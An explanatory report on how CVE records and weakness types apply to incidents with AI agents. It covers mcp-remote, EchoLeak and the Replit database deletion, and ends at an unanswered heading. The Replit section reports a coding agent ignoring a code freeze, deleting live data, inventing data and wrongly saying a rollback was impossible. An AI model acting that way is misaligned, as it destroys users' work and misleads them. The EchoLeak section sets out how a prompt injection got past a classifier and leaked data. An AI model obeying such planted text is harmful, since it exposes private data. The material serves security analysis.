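# Classifying security incidents that involve AI agents: vulnerabilities, operational failures and mixed cases

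## What CVE numbers, severity scores and incident records are for

When an AI agent leaks or destroys data, the incident is mostly recorded in systems that security specialists built for ordinary software. Those systems fit some agent incidents well and others hardly at all. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data. That leak, known as EchoLeak, is on the public list of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The deletion has no entry on the list, although it affected a real customer and EchoLeak was a demonstration.

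An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or email. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent clearing an inbox reads a message, picks a tool, looks at the result and picks again, perhaps two hundred times. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out how to report attacks on agents, likewise distinguishes agent incidents, which unfold over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, from incidents with older AI systems, which might give investigators a single input and a single output.

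The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. It offers the model a set of tools, runs the ones the model calls, holds the passwords and permissions, and keeps the memory. Security people already treat the two as separate. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the quality of AI-assisted security work depends heavily on the harness and the context, not just on the model. The distinction matters for classification because a programmer can usually find and change the code that causes a harness bug, but there is no such line of code behind a model's bad decision.

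### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, incident, near miss

A hypothetical program that dental practices use to send invoices gives each patient a link ending in the invoice's number. The program shows whichever invoice has that number without checking who is asking. The missing check is a *weakness*, a type of mistake that programmers make in many products. Its presence in this program, where a stranger can use it to read other people's invoices, is a *vulnerability*. A ten-line script that counts upward through the numbers and saves every page is an *exploit*. One night in March, somebody runs the script against a practice in Leeds and takes 4,000 invoices. This is an *incident*, with a date, a victim and a loss. The same person then tries a practice in York, but its server happens to be off for repairs, so this attempt is a *near miss*.

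One vulnerability can lead to hundreds of incidents, or to none if nobody exploits it. An incident can also happen without a vulnerability, for example when a receptionist who has permission to edit invoices deletes the wrong year's records.

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, conventional security reporting assumes that a malicious actor exploits a vulnerability and an operator suffers the harm. AI safety reporting starts with a harm and treats the AI system as its possible source. The OECD definition they use takes this second approach, defining an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. An agent can appear in either kind of report, as the target of an attack or as the source of harm.

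### How a flaw gets its number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list exists so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security told the July forum that the program was there to solve a naming problem. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many are suppliers who number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sets out the rules they follow, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August.

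The rulebook's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, outsiders read the data, alter it or make it unavailable). The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part is broad and doesn't mention an attacker. An agent that deletes files its user had told it not to touch has arguably violated a policy.

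At least some CNAs read the definition more narrowly. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for software around the programming language Erlang, publishes a checklist. Its criteria include whether the attacker gains something they should not have access to and whether a change to the product itself would fix the problem. When an agent makes a mistake with access that its user gave it, there is no attacker, so the mistake fails the first of these criteria.

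Several narrower rules bear on agents too:

- A CNA may not decide on a number solely because the product is AI.
- Services count as products, so an assistant that runs only in its supplier's cloud qualifies. Products that were never publicly available should get no numbers, which leaves out agents that a company builds for its own staff.
- The ability to slip past an "inherently imperfect" detector should not normally count as a vulnerability. Many filters against prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, would seem to fit that description.
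- Default settings that produce surprising security behaviour should count. Well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not.

The rule about defaults could determine whether damage done by an agent leads to a CVE number. If an agent ships with write access to live databases turned on, and the documentation barely mentions it, a CNA might well call that a vulnerability. The CNA probably wouldn't assign a number if the customer had turned the access on, even if the agent did the same damage.

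Whether flaws in the model itself should get CVE numbers is less settled. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition, and that the numbers belong to the software around the model. A CVE Program working group leans the same way. According to the October *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get numbers, and it stressed that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. If a case is still unclear after an honest effort, under the rulebook CNAs should err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

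The CNA with the most fitting scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. Suppose the flaw in the invoicing program is already public. If the supplier has announced in advance that it will not assign a number, says so within 72 hours, or does not respond in that time, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The process is slower when the flaw is still secret. A finder who is told by the supplier that no vulnerability exists has to open a dispute. If the supplier accepts the flaw but declines to number it, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort, or assign the number directly if the finder is a CNA with the right scope.

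If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree, but they can overrule a supplier that finds none. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs one of the CNAs of last resort, reports that this commonly happens with suppliers that have a "bug bar", meaning they assign CVE numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. MITRE also takes requests for CVE numbers for products whose supplier is not a CNA. The requester must say what the flaw affects, categorise it, and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid.

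CNAs also have to decide how many CVE numbers to assign to a report. The CVE Program's glossary defines a vulnerability as independently fixable if it can be fixed without fixing another. Two independently fixable flaws should get two numbers. If one flaw arises only when the other does, they count as a single vulnerability, and a CNA in doubt should assign one number. In *The CVE program's new rules*, a comment on the 2024 edition of the rules, the code-scanning company Semgrep called the definition too vague to be of practical use.

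This vagueness matters for agents because many products share a few models. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions, the number of CVE numbers assigned depends on whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE number; if not, one number covers them all. For prompt injection, this means deciding whether anyone can build a safe agent on a model that sometimes follows instructions in the text it reads, and engineers disagree about that.

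Anyone may dispute a finding, a CVE assignment or the wording of a record. Under the CVE Program's 2022 dispute policy, which its Board revised in July 2025, the objector sends written reasons to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). The CNA has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. The losing party can appeal to the Root, then to the Top-Level Root, and finally to the Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case and whose decision is final. In one case from the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a second CNA took up a researcher's report against a supplier that was itself a CNA, and the second CNA eventually published the record.

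Disputes of this sort often end with both opinions recorded. A CVE record can keep a "disputed" tag permanently, and at the October 2025 meeting some participants wanted a panel to settle such cases while others preferred to let users read both sides. The tag is rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 40,480 records with a 2025 number, of which 120 were under dispute in early January and 85 had gone from published to rejected. Beardsley offers several explanations, including that most records are basically fine and that the process is so tiresome that few people bother. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out everyone who never requested a number.

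### What the record, the type and the score contain

A CVE record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect. It must give the type or cause of the flaw, though since version 4.2.0 a CNA that cannot yet determine this may add it later. It needs a description in English and at least one public reference other than the record itself. It should also identify the versions that contain the flaw and those that fix it.

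CNAs should identify the type of vulnerability using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. A CVE number identifies the missing check in one invoicing program, while the CWE entry groups it with every other program that lacks the same check, so that people can count and prevent that kind of mistake. Because CWE sorts mistakes by root cause, what looks like one problem can fall under different entries. CWE has an entry for software that fails to neutralise untrusted input when it builds a prompt. However, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, warns that a different entry may fit if the software drew on third-party sources it should never have trusted. This can happen in *indirect* prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives in content the agent reads.

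The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, and how much it could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rulebook does not list a score among a CVE record's required contents. MITRE finds it resource-intensive to add scores and CWE types to records for other people's products, and it prioritizes covering more flaws over adding detail to each record.

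CVE-2024-3303 describes a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform where programmers keep their code. The record lists the versions in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list. CIRCL's copy links the record to the CWE entry on prompts and gives it a CVSS score of 6.4, or medium. The score reflects high possible damage to confidentiality and integrity, but also a complex attack that requires an account with some privileges. Another field lists exploitation as "none".

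That last field comes closest to recording harm, but it covers only whether attackers use the flaw. The CVE number, CWE type and CVSS score do not record whether anyone suffered a loss. If the thief in Leeds had taken four million invoices instead of four thousand, the entry for the invoicing program would be the same. This suits the systems' purpose, because a practice in Bristol needs to know that its software is vulnerable whether or not anyone in Leeds has been harmed. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made the related point at the CVE Program's forum that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organisation needs other information, such as signs of active exploitation, to decide what to fix first.

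### Operational failures and mixed cases

Suppose the practice in Leeds now hands its invoicing to an agent. The agent is asked to tidy up duplicates and deletes a year of genuine invoices, using the same access the receptionist had. This is an *operational failure*, meaning harm that an agent causes through access it was given, with no attacker and no recognised vulnerability in the product.

Suppose an agent looking for a missing invoice notices that the link ends in a number, tries other numbers, and downloads strangers' bills. The program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see a bill, and that vulnerability deserves a CVE number. But no criminal exploited it, and a report that described only the missing check would omit that the agent used the flaw without being asked to. An incident is a *mixed case* if a full account of it must include both the agent's own unintended conduct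 and a vulnerability or an attacker.

Both are working terms that no standard defines. Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard even for security incidents with agents, where an attacker is present and older practice offers the most help. An incident can also move from one category to the other later. It is an operational failure if nobody has recognised a vulnerability, and under the right of first refusal, the company that sold the agent usually decides first whether there is one. If the company later declares a default setting unsafe and gets a CVE number for it, the same lost invoices become a mixed case.

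## Two flaws with CVE numbers: mcp-remote and EchoLeak

Some security problems with agents have little to do with the model. One example is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a small program that connects AI assistants to tools on other people's servers. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake, and it fits the CVE system very well.

### A login address that ran as a command

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard from November 2024 that lets assistants use outside data and tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the assistant's application connects to it. At first these servers ran on the user's own machine, and applications such as Claude Desktop could connect only to local ones. When developers began hosting servers elsewhere, mcp-remote let these applications use them. It runs on the user's machine, where the application connects to it as if it were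 a local server, and it passes messages between the application and the remote server. The network company Cloudflare and the login service Auth0 covered mcp-remote in their documentation.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the flaw to how the program handled logins. (RCE, or remote code execution, lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine.) When a remote server requires a login, mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its login page and opens that address in a browser. The flawed versions did not clean up the address first. On Windows, they opened it with a library that passed it to PowerShell, a command shell that treats some pieces of text as commands to run. A malicious server could therefore send a command in place of an address, and the user's machine would run it. JFrog's researchers demonstrated this by making a Windows machine open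 its calculator. On macOS and Linux, the library doesn't use a shell, so an attacker could start programs but had limited control over what they did.

Users of versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 were at risk if they connected to a malicious or compromised server. They were also at risk if the connection was unencrypted and an attacker on the same local network could replace the server's replies. JFrog considered this second route likely because people tend to trust servers on their own network. Glen Maddern, the program's main maintainer, promptly fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16.

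JFrog is a CNA, so it could assign a CVE number to its own discovery. It reserved the number on 23 June and published the official record, the CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), on 9 July. The flaw is classified as CWE-78, which covers programs that let outside text reach the operating system as a command. Its CVSS score is 9.6 because an attacker needs no account and little skill and can take over the whole machine. The score would be 10 if the user didn't have to make the connection. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment 24 minutes after publication that listed exploitation as "none", so it doesn't cover anything attackers did later.

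The flaw clearly meets every test for a CVE number. Anyone could download the product. The mistake is in its code, and an attacker who exploits it gains control of a machine they have no right to use. A small change to the product fixes the flaw, and users can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. The flaw also meets the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's narrower criteria, which cover what an attacker gains and whether the fix is in the product itself.

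Only the choice of which product to name required judgment. The record names only mcp-remote, though PowerShell ran the command and the library called PowerShell, so either of those could have been blamed. Rule 4.2.14 of the CNA rulebook covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions. A program can use this library safely if it cleans the address first. mcp-remote didn't, so on that reading the CVE number belongs to it.

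The language model plays no part in this attack, which happens while the software is still setting up the connection, before the model has received anything from the server. A better model, or one that always followed its instructions, would leave the user just as exposed.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

The model plays a large part in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The start-up Aim Security found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and published its account in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

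The attack started with an email to someone at the target company. The email contained instructions for a language model, but Aim worded them as if they were meant for the human reader and never mentioned Copilot. This wording got the email past Microsoft's classifier for catching messages that carry instructions for its AI.

Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. To answer, Copilot searches the user's emails, files and chats and copies relevant passages into the prompt. An attacker can't know what the employee will ask, so Aim filled the email with text on many common office topics to make the search more likely to pick it up. The prompt then contained the attacker's instructions alongside the employee's private documents. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the address of an image.

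The attack still had to get past two defences. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites on request. The browser tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and the Microsoft service passed the request, with the information in the image's address, to the attacker's server.

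Copilot is one of the simplest systems that count as agents here, since it only searched and wrote a reply. An agent that can also send email or run programs would give an attacker more ways to get data out.

Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated capability, a working proof that harm is possible, with no known victim. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, though, because a leak by this route would probably have looked to a customer like an image loading from a Microsoft address.

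A CVE number is less useful after a repair of this kind. Users of mcp-remote can find out from its CVE record which version to remove, but Copilot's customers had no version to check and no decision to make. Under the CNA rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm or if people other than the supplier need to act on it or assess their risk. The case for numbering EchoLeak rests mostly on significant harm, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

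### The model's obedience or the application's design

EchoLeak has one CVE number, but Microsoft could have broken the attack chain in several places. The classifier missed instructions in a stranger's email, Copilot put that email in the same prompt as private files, and the model followed the instructions. The link filter also had a gap, and an approved site forwarded requests to unapproved ones.

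One way to look for the flaw is to remove one part of the chain at a time. If somebody pastes the same email into a chatbot that has no private files and can't load images, the model may well follow the email's instructions, and the result is an odd reply. Under the CNA rules, behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability, so following the instructions would not qualify on its own. But the rest of the chain is also harmless on its own. If the model had not followed the instructions, it would not have written the employee's secrets into an image address, and the forwarding service would have had nothing to forward.

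The attack needed both a model that followed instructions in the text it read and a route out of Copilot, so the experiment doesn't settle which of them was the flaw. Microsoft knew how to close the route, but nobody knows how to reliably keep a language model from following such instructions. Because the CVE system tracks problems that people can fix, it has a reason to assign the number to the route.

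Security researchers were working on this problem before there were agents to attack. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) is a long thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems got CVE numbers. It treats flaws in a learning algorithm separately from flaws in a model object, meaning one particular trained model. The difference matters in practice because someone can withdraw and replace a trained model, but a flaw in an algorithm may appear in every model trained with it. The paper answers some of its questions and leaves others open because they might need an entirely new way of managing vulnerabilities.

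NVIDIA has since given a firmer answer, which is that the numbers belong to applications and frameworks (the software that loads and runs models). NVIDIA sorts most of the CVEs that people propose for models into three groups:

- mistakes in the software around the model, such as poor handling of user sessions
- supply-chain problems, such as a tampered model file or poisoned training data
- statistical behaviour that comes with machine learning, such as memorising training data or being open to adversarial inputs

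NVIDIA thinks only mistakes in the surrounding software naturally fit CVE. To test a particular case, it asks whether the model has failed at its intended function, inference, in a way that violates a security property. It also asks whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it, rather than just be another label for a kind of attack that works on all models. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost every case.

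For the model inside Copilot, both answers seem to be no. It followed instructions in the text it received, as its makers had trained it to do, and other models of the time had the same weakness. A CVE for the model would have recorded only that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which people already knew. For Copilot itself, both answers are yes. An office assistant should not send a user's files to strangers, and Microsoft was responsible for closing this particular route. Microsoft's CVE is for Copilot, which is consistent with NVIDIA's position.

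NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, an attack on databases. The attacker sends a website carefully built queries and works out private data from the responses, one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website for passing the queries to it.

This comparison is helpful up to a point. A web programmer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from the commands in a database query. A developer building on a language model cannot, because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. The developer has to limit what the model can see and what can leave the application, and NVIDIA recommends access controls, monitoring and output filters. The conclusion still holds, but "fixed" means less for EchoLeak than for mcp-remote, where version 0.1.16 removed the mistake. Microsoft closed one route by which data could leave the system,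 but the model can still be manipulated through the text it receives.

NVIDIA also relies on only the first half of the CVE definition. The second half, on violations of a security policy, makes it easier to justify a CVE for a model. If a supplier sold a model on the promise that it ignores instructions in documents, and a certain kind of document regularly made it follow them, a CNA could reasonably find that this violated a security policy. The answer to NVIDIA's question about the model's "intended" function would then depend on what the supplier had promised.

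NVIDIA allows one exception, for models backdoored through their training data. An attacker who adds malicious samples to that data can make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, while it behaves normally otherwise. The damage is then in one identifiable file, and users could use a CVE number to find out which file to delete. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from will often work better.

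### The CVE Program's unfinished guidance on AI

The CVE Program has been working on the same problem since 2024, with slow progress. Its AI Working Group grew out of a few informal meetings. At the August meeting of the CVE Board (2024), members asked whether they should have voted on creating the group, and the Board ordered a draft charter. In October, at a workshop of the CVE Program (2024), the presenters of the new CNA rules named technology-neutral assignment as one of the three biggest changes. It opens CVE assignment to cloud, AI and any other technology.

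Agreeing on what counted as an AI flaw was difficult. By early January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get numbers. It then surveyed its members about specific cases, and the CVE Board (2025) heard later that month that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The members had volunteered to think about the problem, so CNAs in general probably agreed even less. The group was also still sorting out basic terms, such as the difference between a model and a system.

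The document became a playbook. The group planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal for AI tags on records, according to the April notes of the CVE Program (2025). Later CVE Program minutes give July as the date for the first draft. The draft reached the Board on 1 October and covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which just loading a model file can run code hidden in it. According to the CVE Program's minutes, members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance that separates vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. Members widely supported adding worked examples to the CVE website.

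No finished playbook appears to have come out since. The CVE Program's forum on AI in July 2026 was about the large number of flaws that AI tools were finding in other software. Participants said the volume of some reports had grown tenfold, and CNAs were struggling to keep up, which may partly explain the delay. The CNA rules that took effect in August still contain no specific guidance on prompt injection.

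According to Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*, an article for the security company Zafran, the group concluded that prompt injections that merely get past a detector generally shouldn't get CVE numbers, but those that produce a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, can. This is a vendor's summary of what it calls early conclusions, so the final wording could differ, but it matches the CNA rules fairly well.

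### Applying the CNA rules to EchoLeak

Rule 4.1.6 covers imperfect detectors, and a classifier that guesses whether an email contains instructions for an AI is clearly one. If Aim had shown only that its wording got past the classifier, Microsoft would have had good grounds to refuse a CVE number.

The rule has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in how a technique is implemented. Copilot's link filter could fall under the implementation exception, because there is a limited number of ways to write a link and the filter's programmers overlooked one. The exception for ineffective techniques is harder to limit. Anyone who believes that no classifier can stop prompt injection could argue that every such classifier is a vulnerability, which would require CNAs to assign a great many CVE numbers. CNAs seem unlikely to read the rule that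 way.

EchoLeak still qualifies for a CVE number because Aim did more than bypass the classifier. It also got private data out of the company, which is a conventional loss of confidentiality. The case also qualifies under the distinction the working group reportedly drew.

It is less obvious whether EchoLeak should have received one number or several. The rules call for separate numbers for vulnerabilities that a supplier can fix independently, and Microsoft could have fixed the link filter without changing the list of approved sites. But the gap in the filter may have had no security impact without a way to reach the attacker's server, in which case it was not a vulnerability by itself. The single number is defensible, but another CNA might have assigned several.

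Rule 4.2.3 forbids deciding whether to assign a CVE number by the type of technology alone, and it covers cloud services as well as AI. Copilot is both, so Microsoft could not have turned Aim down just because models are unpredictable or because the service runs on Microsoft's own machines. A CNA may still refuse to assign a number to an AI flaw because it sees no security impact or regards the behaviour as expected. To the person who reported the flaw, this can look much like a refusal based on the technology.

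Rule 4.2.14, which easily settled the mcp-remote case, is harder to apply to EchoLeak. Copilot was vulnerable partly because it used a language model, so the choice between one CVE number and many depends on the disputed question of whether anyone can use such a model securely. Under the same rule, CNAs that are unsure should give each known vulnerable product a separate number. For prompt injection, that may be the most useful instruction in the rulebook, because CNAs can follow it without first settling the dispute.

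CNAs have assigned CVE numbers to flaws in individual products. In August 2026, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for agent developers, was assigned CVE-2026-78379. One of the tools runs program code on the agent's machine and is meant to ask a human first. According to CIRCL's listing, a crafted prompt could get the agent to call that tool through another one, with the consent request switched off. The CVE number applies to the tools, whichever model the agent uses, and version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

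A single CVE number for all of prompt injection would be of little use, because it would never be closed and no scanner could check for it. But separate numbers make the catalogue look like a list of unrelated flaws in dozens of products, when the products share a weakness that none of their suppliers can remove.

Rule 4.4.3, which favours assignment in unclear cases, was hardly needed for EchoLeak. It matters more for cases like the seven ChatGPT issues Keller mentions, which attackers might use to leak personal data. Keller says such cases typically get no number because they concern how a system behaves and not a discrete defect that somebody can patch. But EchoLeak also concerned how a system behaves, and Microsoft patched it. If the ChatGPT issues could really expose personal data, they belong on the same side of the working group's line as EchoLeak, and rule 4.4.3 would favour assigning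 numbers even if there were some doubt. The difference in treatment may depend on the habits of the supplier that decides first.

This leaning towards assignment makes sense because a CVE number gives people a shared reference. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* borrows the idea that CVE numbers are "boundary objects", things that people from different trades can all point to even if they understand them differently. A model developer and a network administrator can both look up CVE-2025-32711 even if they never agree on what EchoLeak was. And if CNAs come to agree about one of these "Vulnerability-like" issues, rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider changing its rules.

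### CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection

A flaw with a number also needs a type, and prompt injection has had its own since November 2024. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian proposed it. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. (LLM stands for large language model.)

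The CWE entry for prompt injection sits under CWE-77, command injection, which covers command languages of every kind. The mcp-remote flaw is classified as CWE-78, which covers only operating-system commands. The two types are related because in both, a program passes untrusted text to something that may act on it. However, PowerShell has a fixed grammar, so a programmer can work out which characters are dangerous, which isn't possible for English.

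The entry is somewhat inconsistent about this. According to its description, a model often cannot recognise a malicious instruction, yet its list of remedies rates cleaning user input as highly effective. One of its worked examples is more convincing. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions, and a user gets the token by asking about it. The suggested repair is an extra instruction to refuse such requests, but the entry adds that the developer could also keep secrets out of the instructions altogether. This second repair works even if the model is easily tricked, and it supports NVIDIA's point because it is a change to the application.

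The entry's notes tell people who assign types to use CWE-1427 only if the mistake lies in how the product builds its prompt. According to the notes, a different type may fit indirect injection, sensitive information that ends up in a prompt by accident, or jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

EchoLeak fits both the description and the warning. Copilot built a prompt from outside data, and the model failed to separate the attacker's words from its proper instructions. Copilot also pulled in a stranger's email that it had no reason to trust. A careful analyst could defend choosing CWE-1427, a type for misplaced trust, or one for the exposure of private data, because people disagree about the root cause.

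Two records from November 2026, both in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, show the difference. In CVE-2026-126767, a logged-in user of the monitoring product REMS can send its chat assistant a message that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. The attacker writes directly to the assistant, and the record's only type is CWE-1427. CVE-2026-123653 is a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix. Its record links to a write-up about injection through AGENTS.md, a file in which programmers leave instructions for coding agents. Here the attacker's text is in something the agent reads, and the record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data.

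Giving both types is a sensible solution, and the CNA rules allow it. But other CNAs don't have to do the same, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss some indirect injections, and it's hard to tell how many. The label is also rare. CIRCL counted 29 records with it in November 2026, two years after it came into use. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0, a major restructuring of the whole list, on 28 October, but the warning about indirect injection did not change.

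### Counting AI flaws in the CVE list

Because the types are unreliable, counting the CVE records that concern AI means reading their descriptions, and there are too many for a person to read. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to read about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system used an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. It put each record into one of three categories: not about AI, AI supply chain (traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on), or adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the AI itself). It then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

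About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were related to AI. Two thirds of these were supply-chain flaws (1.05% of all records), and the rest were adversarial (0.52%, or some 670 records). mcp-remote would presumably count as a supply-chain case and EchoLeak as an adversarial one. Adversarial records became more common from 2024 on, though some of NIST's attack types hardly appeared.

The split gives limited support to the working group's view that most problems lie in the software around models. CNAs have long known how to number traditional flaws but have been unsure about adversarial ones, so the list would lean towards traditional flaws even if both kinds were equally common. The adversarial figure is also sensitive to small errors. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, that alone would have produced about 630 of them, nearly the whole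 category. CVE descriptions are often only a sentence or two long, which would have made labelling harder, and Maugeri recommends that later studies also use the full advisories that the records link to.

The study could count only flaws that already had CVE numbers. If an agent wipes a database with the access its user gave it, the incident will appear in the results only if a CNA has first decided that something in the product was a vulnerability. A better classifier would not change this.

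## A deleted database with no CVE: the Replit case

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want, a practice called vibe coding. The company runs the agent, the finished app and the app's database, and it markets the service to people who can't program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies, and posting about it on X almost every day.

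### The freeze, the deletion and the rollback

Lemkin loved Replit at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a 17 July post in which he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, although he was on course to spend $8,000 a month. Within a day he was complaining that the agent hid bugs by making up data and reports.

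Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Replit had no switch that would have blocked changes, so the freeze depended on the agent following written instructions. According to Analytics India Magazine, a file told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. SaaStr adds that Lemkin repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, though The Register reports the eleven warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

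On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database. By SaaStr's count, it held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran some queries, got empty results, and then ran destructive commands.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and acted without permission. Fortune (2025) quotes it as saying it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", though Lemkin had been building on Replit for about nine days. The agent also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes.

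Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July in a post quoted by NDTV, confirming that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. (Programmers try things out in development, while production is the live system that customers use.) Masad called this unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, and promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* adds that, according to Masad, the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which could explain its mistake about the rollback.

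Replit then gave its apps separate development and production databases. According to its announcement, which PulseAugur copied, Replit apps had previously used a single database for both. The company also added a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes with users but doesn't make them. In its current documentation, Replit says the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one.

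Lemkin and Replit agree that the agent deleted live data, and Replit has confirmed the setup that gave the agent access to it. The wording of the freeze, the eleven warnings and the number of records come only from Lemkin. The agent's messages come from screenshots he posted, and both The Register and TechTarget wrote only that these appeared to be genuine. Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, but a Fast Company interview with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

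The agent's explanation of its own behaviour is the weakest evidence. The model produced the word "panicked" when Lemkin demanded an explanation, and it was also wrong about the rollback. A log of its commands would be much more reliable. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

### Testing the deletion against the CVE definition

The product is Replit, a publicly available service. Lemkin's app is a poor candidate because the shared database came from Replit, and other people's apps had it too.

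The weakness is harder to name because at least three things went wrong. The model didn't follow an instruction, the platform couldn't enforce a freeze, and development work used the same database as live customers. Replit couldn't patch the model's decision. The lack of an enforceable freeze is a missing feature, and a CNA would be unlikely to assign it a CVE ID unless Replit had advertised that feature. The shared database is the best candidate because it was a design choice that Replit could and did change.

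Nobody exploited the shared database. The agent was working for Lemkin and used access it already had. A CNA doesn't need evidence of a real attack, since the definition covers anything that "can be exploited", but it would want to know how an attack might work.

The harm itself fits the definition well. Lemkin was without his database for about a day, which is a loss of availability. Rule 4.1.2 of the CNA rulebook includes a decrease in a target's availability in its examples of a security impact, along with an increase in an attacker's access.

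Applying the second half of the definition requires identifying which security policy the agent violated. Lemkin's order to make no changes was explicit, but it was his own rule for his own project, written as a request to a language model, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. If every user instruction were a security policy, CNAs would have to assign a CVE number whenever an agent disobeyed one. An implicit policy that development work must not destroy live data is easier to defend. Masad came close to accepting that such a policy existed when he said the deletion "should never be possible".

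Most CNAs would probably decline to assign a CVE because there was no attacker, even though Replit could fix the problem by changing its product. On this view, Lemkin is like an employer whose new assistant shredded the wrong files. He can complain about the assistant, and perhaps about the agency that sent them, but the lock on the filing cabinet was fine. The deletion may also lack a CVE simply because nobody requested one.

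### Was the shared database an insecure default?

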